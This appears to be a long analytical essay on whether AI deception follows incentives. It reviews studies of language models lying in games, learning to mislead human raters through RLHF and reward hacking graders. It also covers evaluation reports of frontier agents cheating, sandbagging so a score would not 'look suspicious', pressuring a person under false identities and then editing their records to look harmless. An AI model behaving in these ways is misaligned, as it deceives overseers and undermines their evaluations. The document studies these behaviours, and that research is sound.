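Some broken announcements didn't benefit the model. In one game, players choose whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go. With three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced. Half of those switches would have lowered its payoff if the others had done as they announced. It may have expected them to switch too, but the incentives the researchers calculated don't explain its behavior.

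The variation between models is a bigger problem for the regularity claim. In the token game with assigned announcements, the rate of broken promises ranged from 0% for Qwen3-30B to 83% for several other models, although all faced the same payoffs. A defender of the claim could reply that Qwen3-30B wasn't capable enough. This has some merit, because in another of the games it missed more than 90% of the chances to gain without harming the group. It may just have been repeating the announcement it was assigned in the prompt.

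That reply works less well for the models that wrote their own promises. When a manager punished players openly, Qwen Plus broke 21.4% of its promises, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 broke none. Nothing suggests that Qwen Plus was more capable than the other four. Differences in training seem the most likely reason it was less honest, since the payoffs didn't differ.

Those rates also changed slightly when the punished player no longer learned who had punished it. GPT-4o went from 0% to 2.4%, and Grok from 0% to 4.3%. Seyedin and colleagues interpret this as models becoming less honest when they are less accountable. But each version ran only five times and the researchers gave no measure of random variation, so these small changes may be due to chance. The manager could still see every contribution, so it isn't clear that breaking a promise had become more profitable.

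The wording of the prompt sometimes affected lying as much as any rule of the game. GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying when reminded that lying is wrong, though Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often. Llama lied less when Taylor and Bergen told it more explicitly what its opponent knew. But in the Crawford–Sobel game, asking for honesty had almost no effect. We therefore can't treat a model's lie rate under one prompt as a stable property of the model.

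Gneezy paid people and let them decide how much they cared about the money. In most of these studies, researchers prompted the model to maximize its own earnings or to win, which is close to telling it that nothing else matters. A person given the same instruction might also lie more, because they could reasonably think bluffing was part of the game. To compare models with people fairly, researchers would have to give people the same instructions, or give models a payoff without telling them to pursue it.

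### Lying in games nobody trained the models to play

The results still give the regularity claim some support that the robots couldn't. Points in Taylor and Bergen's games were never used to train the models, yet 11 of the models lied more when a lie could affect the other player's choice. A misleading strategy can therefore appear in a situation that training never covered, and whether it appears can depend on whether it would work.

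Someone who holds the exploitation claim can explain this too. Developers train language models to follow instructions and achieve users' goals. A model that lies when told to earn as many points as possible may be applying a habit that training rewarded in many other tasks. These studies can't test that explanation, because the researchers used models that had already been trained. If it is correct, incentives in the game help to predict deception, but only because training taught the model to pursue whatever goal the prompt gives it.

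We also don't know how much the points matter to the models. Gneezy's players took their money home, whereas a language model gets nothing from 20 points in a prompt. A model that tells the truth in such a game may be honest, or it may not have taken the points seriously. One that lies may be treating the game as harmless fiction. Models could therefore lie either more often or less often when the consequences are real.

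Most of the games were also too short for receivers to learn whether to trust the sender. Taylor and Bergen didn't measure whether anybody believed the messages, and the announcements in Shi and colleagues' study had no audience. Signaling theory suggests that deception should become less useful as receivers stop trusting messages, but a single exchange can't test this. When Bhandary and colleagues let agents see how truthful their neighbors had been, the overall lie rate hardly changed, although attacks after a promise of peace became rarer.

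Imitation may also explain part of the behavior. Language models are trained on a lot of text about game theory, poker and sales, and they may recognize a familiar kind of game and play the expected role, even a deceptive one. Taylor and Bergen accept that this is possible, though they think their mix of games and free-form messages is unlikely to appear often in training text. Simple copying of typical human behavior can't fully explain the results, because models trained on broadly similar text behave very differently under the same payoffs.

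If language models' deception comes largely from imitating people, it should depend on how much a situation resembles one in which people usually lie. Researchers could test this by presenting the same game as two stories, such as a sales negotiation and a conversation between a doctor and a patient, with identical payoffs and equally trusting receivers. A model that responds only to payoffs should lie equally often in both.

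## Does deception follow incentives when AI systems are trained and used outside games?

Other researchers have tested how training shapes a model's honesty by choosing the reward themselves, training a model on it, and comparing its behavior before and after. They found that rewarding answers that please people can make a model more misleading, even though nobody asked it to mislead. But models given the same chance to cheat differ widely in how often they do, so incentives alone don't determine what a model will do.

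### Rewarding approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win human approval. Some answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote short programs. As with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp, the reward came from a stand-in for human judges. A network trained on people's ratings scored the answers to the questions. The programming model was rewarded according to whether its programs passed the two simplest tests available, because the researchers had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests.

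People then judged work the models produced before and after this training. Experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
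| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote.

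Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The tasks were the same and people were just as easy to fool, but fooling them no longer earned a reward. This comparison, which wasn't possible in the robot experiments, favors the exploitation claim.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and readers had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. With an hour, they might have caught many of the errors they missed.

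Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of hired evaluators. They rewarded a small model that already had safety training for getting a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

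The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model being trained learned to discourage users from booking instead. As with the corrected speed test for digital organisms, blocking one way of earning the reward left another available.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A low average rate of misleading answers can hide a high rate among the people who are easiest to mislead. The simulated users were language models following a script, so the experiment doesn't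 show how many real people would reward such behavior.

### Rewarding sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles, and told them to stay truthful. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. They then trained the model to write more messages like the one the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

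Another model then compared 1,024 new messages per task with their sources and flagged false or misleading ones. The table gives two figures after training, first for the simpler method and then for the version with comments.

| Flagged messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
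| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

Most of the rates rose, but the paper's abstract makes the increases look larger and tidier than they are. It reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is about three more pitches in every 1,024. It pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that increase came from a different training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49.

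Better performance and more false claims also didn't always go together. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with one method and 40% with the other, while its sales hardly improved. Llama became better at attracting attention on social media and posted less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation in sales rose again for both models and both methods. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and false social media posts became rarer in three of the four cases.

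The sales task is close to the case of the shop's assistant, except that the simulated customers couldn't check the seller's claims or learn from a purchase. They saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that a watch case advertised as silicone had no stated material in its product description. They also never received a product, so they couldn't learn to distrust the seller. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they too were choosing between pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize fabricated information. Their experiment therefore shows what competition rewards when receivers can't check or adapt, the conditions in which deception should do best according to signaling theory.

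### Spread beyond the rewarded behavior

Training may make a model mislead more often even if nobody rewards it for misleading. Suppose half of a model's pitches are vivid and half are plain, and 4% of the vivid ones and 1% of the plain ones contain an invented detail. If customers like vivid writing and don't care about the invented details, training might make vivid pitches 1.2 times as likely as before and plain ones 0.8 times as likely. The share of pitches with an invented detail would then rise from 2.5% to 2.8%.

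Soubki and colleagues produced this effect in a small simulated learner. They rewarded only the quality of its actions, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. Developers who want honest models therefore have to check both whether their graders reward lies and what tends to accompany the answers their graders score highly.

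Habits can also carry over to different tasks. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one setting consistently appeared in related settings, and often in quite different ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, summarizes a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that training on overt reward hacking increased bad behavior on prompts unlike those in the training. The suggested reason is that the model learned to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

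MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in its training prompts that exploiting the flaw is acceptable. The model can then earn reward from the exploit without going against its instructions. This partly limited the spread, though later work found that inoculation prompting can still leave unwanted habits.

That result complicates the exploitation claim. The grader can reward the same exploit under both framings, yet the model behaves differently elsewhere. To predict what a language model will do outside its training, we need to know both what was rewarded and how the model interpreted it. The robots' networks were too simple for this kind of interpretation.

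If bad habits generalize, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a dataset of realistic situations in areas such as health and education, and used reinforcement learning to reward traits including truthfulness. They designed the experiment to test whether the improvement lasts and extends beyond the training situations. This complements the reward-hacking experiments, because a developer would also want to know whether rewarding honesty about medical questions makes a model honest about insurance.

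### Learning to follow the grader

A model can earn high scores by doing the task well or by working out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards doing the task well. To tell them apart, the Apollo and OpenAI researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

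The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that was impossible to finish without breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
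|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version sided with the grader in both conditions. It broke the promise about as often without any invented documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the striking change was the drop to 9%. It mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task.

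This is some of the best evidence for part of the regularity claim. When the researchers changed what the model expected to be rewarded for, its honesty changed too. Predictions based on incentives alone would have been accurate for this version but much less accurate for the earlier one, whose behavior changed by only 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for the later one. The model seems to have learned its sensitivity to the grader in training, as the exploitation claim would suggest.

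The pattern also appeared when the stakes were trivial. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference on details such as quotation marks, but their choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a separate test, the researchers compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b with one trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

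None of these o3 versions was a finished product, and the promise-breaking result comes from a single task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't produce a strong preference for the grader in every model. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3.

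*Physics of RL* suggests one reason for such differences. In its mathematical model, habits that work in particular tasks compete with reasoning about what will be rewarded, and more varied training makes that reasoning more likely to win. In an invented example, an AI system gets 10,000 rounds of training. If the rounds are split across ten tasks, each task can reinforce its own habit 1,000 times. If they are split across 1,000 tasks, each of those habits gets only ten rounds, but a general habit of working out what will be rewarded can benefit from all 10,000. The general habit could therefore become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

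*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework also predicts that, with total compute fixed, varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. Developers often add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, but if the prediction is right, adding more graded tasks may strengthen a habit of pleasing the grader, because that habit works across many of them.

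If the grader reliably detects and rewards honesty, a model that pursues only a high score will be honest as long as it expects to be graded. The model may be dishonest when the grader makes mistakes or when it concludes that nobody is grading it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested flawed graders in four training environments, including one in which a model evaluated its own work. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

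### Cheating, and misleading people about it

Much of the recent evidence from frontier systems concerns cheating, which does not always involve deception. A student who looks up an answer in a forbidden book cheats, but deceives the teacher only if they present the answer as unaided work or deny using the book. The distinction is harder to draw for AI agents, because an automated grader may accept a result as genuine without anyone asking how the agent got it.

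The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Over 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

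Constantin also writes that most models would not admit to having done anything wrong. According to the institute, when researchers asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. But some acknowledged what they had done and said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Those models were mistaken or making a bad excuse, but they didn't hide what they had done. The share of answers that fail to admit wrongdoing therefore overstates how often the models deceived anyone.

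The models' reasoning didn't settle the matter either. They often wrote nothing about cheating before they did it, but sometimes a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The institute says it uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. In its own test records, CAISI, a US government evaluator, also found cases of agents exploiting graders and finding existing solutions.

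Some cases do involve concealment. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers cite one from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If that reasoning reflects why it acted, this looks like intentional deception, because the model made its work worse to leave a false impression.

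In August 2026 the institute reported a more serious incident, which Stokel-Walker describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 used false identities to pressure a real person who maintained a software project. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The person refused its request, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Nobody had specifically told the agent to deceive anyone, though the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, and some prompts contained errors.

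The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overstepping and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its records, so routine checks of those records could have caught every case. Like the cases in the surveys, these incidents don't show how often agents deceive people.

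### Same opportunity, different behavior

The security startup Gray Swan published comparable rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ran AI agents through the same 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

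The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google made both Gemini models in the table, so the difference can't be explained only by some companies being more careful than others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) emphasizes the improvement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. The evaluator METR had earlier detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but models from the same developer can evidently behave differently.

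These figures make it hard to forecast misconduct from opportunities alone. But the same scenario may give different models different incentives. A model that can finish a task honestly gains little from a shortcut, whereas a weaker model may have no other way to succeed. A fairer comparison would include only tasks that all the models can solve, or only tasks that none of them can. The British institute found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

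Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents largely removes the difference in ability, because every agent ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and could share their work. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that cheating would earn no credit. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the automated grader. The exploit spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had gone through the whole problem set.

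14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the others' work, boycotted the exploit or filed complaints. The cheaters gave the grader false proofs, so they misled it in the functional sense. But the exploit was in a library that every agent could read, so others could object. All the agents had the same underlying model and the same reward for passing the grader, but each had a different assigned personality and saw different messages, which may explain why some cheated and others complained.

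The August incident shows a similar contrast between models. The institute examined 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. Nineteen actions are too few to rank the models reliably, and they include several kinds of behavior besides deception.

Experts drew different lessons from that incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that the agents had done what people built and asked them to do, since their task was to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorized routes when these seemed useful, although the companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He also said the science is too immature to show whether such behavior is inevitable. Mitchell's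 explanation fits the exploits better than the agents' later effort to look harmless, which the task had not called for. Hobbhahn is right that the behavior is hard to prevent, but the models that stayed within bounds are evidence that it is not inevitable.

Low cheating rates should also be read with some caution, because a model may behave well when it recognizes a test. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, one model followed users' preferences over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between users and a grader as a test and sided with the users. A company choosing a model for the shop's assistant would therefore want to check the model's conversations with ordinary customers as well as its score on a tracker.

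## How much should a toy result change our expectations, and what would change them more?

A shop can test its own assistant, but nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Forecasts about future systems have to rest partly on indirect evidence such as the robots. The argument from toy games to advanced AI has four steps:

1. Optimizers find misleading signals when those signals pay.
2. Optimizers shape advanced AI.
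3. The training or use of advanced AI will reward misleading people.
4. Nothing else in training will outweigh that reward.

If all four hold, advanced AI will mislead people. Toy experiments are evidence almost entirely about the first. They show that optimizers can find misleading signals, but the red soldier in the hidden-role game didn't learn to deceive, though it could have gained by doing so. We already know that optimizers shape advanced AI, because developers routinely use reinforcement learning. Whether training rewards a model for misleading people depends on the graders, and experiments that train models on human approval are much better evidence about that. The robot experiments can't show whether honesty training would outweigh such a reward, because the robots had no honesty training.

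Becoming more confident in the first step may add little by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the first step a probability of 0.9 and is certain of the second, that optimizers shape advanced AI. They give the third and fourth steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, each assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.18. If the robot result made this person certain of the first step, the total would rise only to 0.20. If evidence about graders instead raised the third step's probability to 0.8, the total would rise from 0.18 to 0.29.

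The third step also does not distinguish training from use. A reward in training changes the system, but a misleading answer in use may bring the shop a sale without changing the assistant. What we know about optimizers applies to use only if use also involves selection, as when a shop tries several assistants and keeps the one that sells most, or if training has already taught the assistant to pursue whatever goal it is given. The regularity claim requires neither condition, so it goes well beyond what the first step can support.

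### How far the robots should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a result should make to a belief:

P(claim | result) = P(claim) × P(result | claim) / P(result)

Here P(result | claim) is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, and P(result) is the overall chance of seeing it, whether the claim is true or false. A result that was likely either way should change our confidence in the claim very little.

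Suppose someone gives the regularity claim a probability of 0.30 before hearing about the robots. They would expect to see something like the misplaced blue lights with probability 0.95 if the claim is true, and still with probability 0.90 if it is false, because the breeding rewarded robots for keeping rivals away from the food. Multiplying gives 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the claim and 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 against it. The new probability is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or about 0.31.

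A different result might have a probability of 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. The same calculation then gives 0.18 divided by 0.25, or 0.72. An example might be a finding that language models reliably rewarded for honesty in training still misled people more as the gain from doing so grew. Someone who believes the regularity claim couldn't count on seeing this in any one study, but someone who thinks deception follows the training reward would be quite surprised by it.

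More results like the robots' would not change our expectations much. Ten independent ones would raise the probability from 0.30 to only 0.42, and toy experiments are often less than independent because they share a laboratory, a simulator and an arena. Selective publication weakens the evidence further. If researchers whose robots stayed honest tended not to write up the result, we would hear about deceptive robots whichever claim was true.

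A different result could have weakened the regularity claim more than the actual result strengthened it. Honest signaling, even where misdirection would have benefited the robots, had a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. Observing it would have lowered belief in the claim from 0.30 to 0.18.

The same robots are much stronger evidence against the belief that a machine can mislead only if a programmer tells it to, because their behavior would be nearly impossible if that belief were true.

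### What a simple model can explain

Philosophers of science have long argued about what very simple models can teach us. A standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of resident live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. All the residents accept mixed neighborhoods, yet the grid soon divides sharply by kind.

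The checkerboard shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, but it doesn't show that they segregated Chicago, where income or discrimination may have been responsible. *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) distinguishes a *how-possibly explanation*, which establishes only that one thing could have happened because of another, from a *how-actually explanation*, which establishes that it did.

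The robot experiments explain how the robots actually came to signal as they did, because Floreano and colleagues varied the breeding rules and observed what changed. But they offer only a possible explanation for a language model's misleading answer. A reward for misleading people could have produced the answer, but so could imitation of human writing or a random choice of words.

A toy model can also describe its target correctly and still fail to predict what the target does. In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (2023), Verreault-Julien argues that some toy models correctly identify a disposition that never shows. Glass, for example, is fragile even when its packaging keeps it from breaking. Similarly, reinforcement learning might dispose AI systems to develop misleading signals while other parts of their training keep those signals from appearing. Someone can therefore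 accept everything the robot experiments show about selection and still expect advanced AI to be honest.

To know whether the packaging will hold, we need to know how the different influences combine. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. Physics has such a theory for falling objects, and a model that leaves out air resistance is still useful because physicists know how to add it back.

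Evolutionary theory can partly predict the robots' behavior, since Hamilton's rule describes how relatedness trades off against the fitness lost by helping. Price's equation also applies to language models, but no theory yet predicts how much honesty training is needed to offset a grader that is easy to fool.

### Looking for results that survive a change of model

Ecologists also lack a single theory that tells them which simplifications matter. In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins proposed building several models of the same thing, each with different simplifications, and trusting the results they share. This method is called *robustness analysis*.

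Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, uses predators and prey as an example. In the simplest model, the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so prey become more common relative to predators. For instance, if b is 0.1, r falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.13. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. Adding a limit on the number of prey removes these endless cycles, but the pesticide still makes prey relatively more common.

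In the four steps Weisberg describes, researchers find a result that several models share, identify the common structure that produces it, interpret both as claims about the world, and test how much they can change the models before the result disappears. The resulting claim has the form "all else equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow".

Misleading signals spread for a while in the equations for the coin game, in the robot arena, and in language models trained on the approval of hurried readers. In each case, receivers responded to the signal, senders gained from the receivers' mistakes, and an optimizer favored whatever produced that gain. The red soldier example showed that diverging interests alone are not enough to make misleading signals spread.

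The result that holds up best across models is that misleading signals tend to spread while receivers still respond to them. Lasting success is much less robust. In the coin game, lying and believing rise and fall in cycles, and Mitri and colleagues found that their robots settled into a stable state in which the lights carried little information.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that if all the models are false, their agreement is no evidence that the shared result is true. Weisberg replied that robustness analysis doesn't confirm a result by itself. It identifies a conditional statement, which is supported by earlier evidence that the mathematics can represent systems of this kind. Applying that statement to a real case requires showing that the structure is present and that no other cause overrides it. For advanced AI, that means showing that training or use rewards the AI for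 misleading people and that honesty training doesn't outweigh the reward, neither of which the robot experiments establish.

Philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give agreement between models. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that treating the models as statistically independent is not a satisfactory defense of robustness analysis. The robot studies plainly aren't independent. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) stress that Levins wanted models that share a biological assumption but differ in their simplifications. The robot studies varied relatedness, group size and the cost of a signal, but food was always scarce, so we can't tell whether crowding is an incidental detail or part of the cause.

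The economist Robert Sugden suggested another way to learn about the world from a model. Sjölin Wirling explains Sugden's idea in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*. A toy model can show us what is possible if its world is credible in the way a realistic novel is, with invented details that fit together and events that unfold plausibly. The robot arena does well by this standard as a story about animals, because hungry creatures crowd around food and those that don't reveal where it is eat more.

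Sjölin Wirling objects that a coherent story can describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen, and nothing in the story shows that this couldn't happen. Readers' sense of what is credible is therefore only as good as what they already know. This may explain some of the appeal of the magazine versions of the robot experiment. Most readers know a great deal about human cheats, which makes cheating robots easy to believe in. But that knowledge doesn't help them judge whether a language model would do the same. For that, they would need to know how graders score its answers and what honesty training does.

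### A theorem about deceptive AI

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris derives deception mathematically from stated assumptions, so we can check which of them produce the result. He imagines AI programs that design their own successors. People can't choose what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas a program might design something entirely unlike itself. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier point.

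Fitness needn't increase in this model, because a program could design a worse successor, which could design an even worse one. To prevent this, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and only ever copies itself, so good designs are never lost. Fitter copies also multiply faster. If two locked lines start out equal in number, and one grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation and the other by 1.1, the first will outnumber the second by nearly 80 to 1 after 50 generations. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest level that any lineage can reach.

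To add deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the computing power that a program receives for being capable, and f_D is what it receives for deceiving human evaluators. The two don't affect each other, either in a program or in the successors it designs. Suppose f_C can be at most 10 and f_D at most 3. The highest possible fitness is then 13, and a program can reach it only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. Since average fitness approaches 13, the population approaches the maximum of both traits.

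The same proof would work if f_D stood for the computing power that programs gained by being polite, because the mathematics doesn't involve signals or false beliefs. Deception takes over because the model assumes that it benefits the programs that use it and doesn't reduce their capability, which is very close to assuming the last two steps of the argument about advanced AI.

The conclusion can reverse if deception reduces capability. Suppose each unit of deception uses up two units of capability. A fully honest program would earn 10, while one that earned 3 by deception would earn only 4 by capability, for a total of 7. The proof would then fail, because the fittest programs would be honest.

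Harris says the model is extremely simplified. It leaves out communication between AI systems, and its evaluators never adapt to what the systems do. If evaluators became more suspicious as deception spread, f_D would shrink, like the payoff from a predatory firefly's false flash.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgment. This would no longer select for programs that deceive human evaluators, though programs might still exploit flaws in the task. The proposal is sensible, but automatic scoring isn't enough if it checks too little, as the simple tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

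### Does greater capability make deception likelier?

The robots' simplicity seems to strengthen the case for worrying about advanced AI. The genome that set a robot's 30 connections would fit in 30 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. If so little is enough to produce misleading signals, a system that can plan and argue will surely mislead people more.

The robots show that misleading others takes very little ability, but they don't show how deception changes as ability increases. Similarly, we can't conclude that adults lie more often than children just because small children can lie. The robots that received the signals had only 30 connections, as did the senders, so the result concerns senders and receivers of equal ability.

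There are better reasons to expect capability to matter. A capable agent can work out what someone else believes, keep a false story consistent, and notice opportunities that a simpler agent would miss. Shkolnikov discusses research by Thilo Hagendorff, who found that newer language models did substantially better than older ones on deception tasks. But the prompts gave the models a goal that they could achieve only by deceiving someone, so the research shows that models have become better at deception but leaves open whether they have become more inclined to deceive.

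A capable agent can also understand norms, reputation and the risk of detection. The robots couldn't tell one another apart, so none of them could get a bad reputation. A language model can recognize that a customer expects an honest answer, that a lie may lose the shop future business, and that somebody may read the conversation later. It may also have less need to lie.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task. It can also fake the result, which earns 10 points if nobody notices and loses 5 points if somebody does. A weak agent that succeeds honestly 20% of the time averages 2 points by trying. If its fakes pass 70% of the time, it averages 5.5 points by faking. A stronger agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages 9 points honestly, so it does better to do the work if its fakes pass at the same rate.

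But greater capability may also improve the fakes. If the stronger agent's fakes pass 98% of the time, it earns 9.7 by faking, and deception is worthwhile again. An agent may also understand a norm without following it. One that understands detection can save its lies for claims that nobody will check, and one that understands reputation can build trust to exploit later, like the enemy in Sobel's model. Greater capability could then make lies rarer but each lie more harmful.

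The effect of capability on deception depends on whether agents get better at honest work faster than they get better at faking it, and on how much the people and programs checking them improve. The robot experiments didn't measure any of these things. The evidence from language models is mixed. Reasoning models lied more in one set of games, but the UK's AI Security Institute found no clear relationship between capability and cheating.

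### How advanced AI differs from toy agents

Advanced AI differs from the robots in more than capability. Some of the other differences make deception more likely, and others could make it more or less likely.

| Difference | Toy agents | Advanced AI | Likely effect on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of payoffs | The rules of one game | Graders in training, and goals that users set | More where graders are easy to fool, less where they check the truth |
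| Meaning of signals | Often none until the agents develop one | Words that people already understand | More at first, because people tend to take words at face value |
| Earlier training | Usually none | Human writing, then training for honesty | Either way, since the model has learned both lying and candor |
| Receivers' adaptation | About as fast as the senders' | Fast if people discover the deception, otherwise slow | More where people can't check |
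| Foresight | None in the robots | Some ability to anticipate consequences | Probably fewer lies, but better chosen ones |

Words already have meanings, so a language model can deceive without a period in which receivers start responding to its signals, which the robots needed. But established meanings also help developers. A grader can compare a sentence with the facts and penalize it if it is false, whereas a robot's light makes no claim to check.

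How receivers adapt depends largely on what institutions do. A regulator could compare 10,000 of the shop assistant's insurance recommendations with the policies on sale and find in a week a pattern that no single customer would notice. The robots had no way to pool their experience like this.

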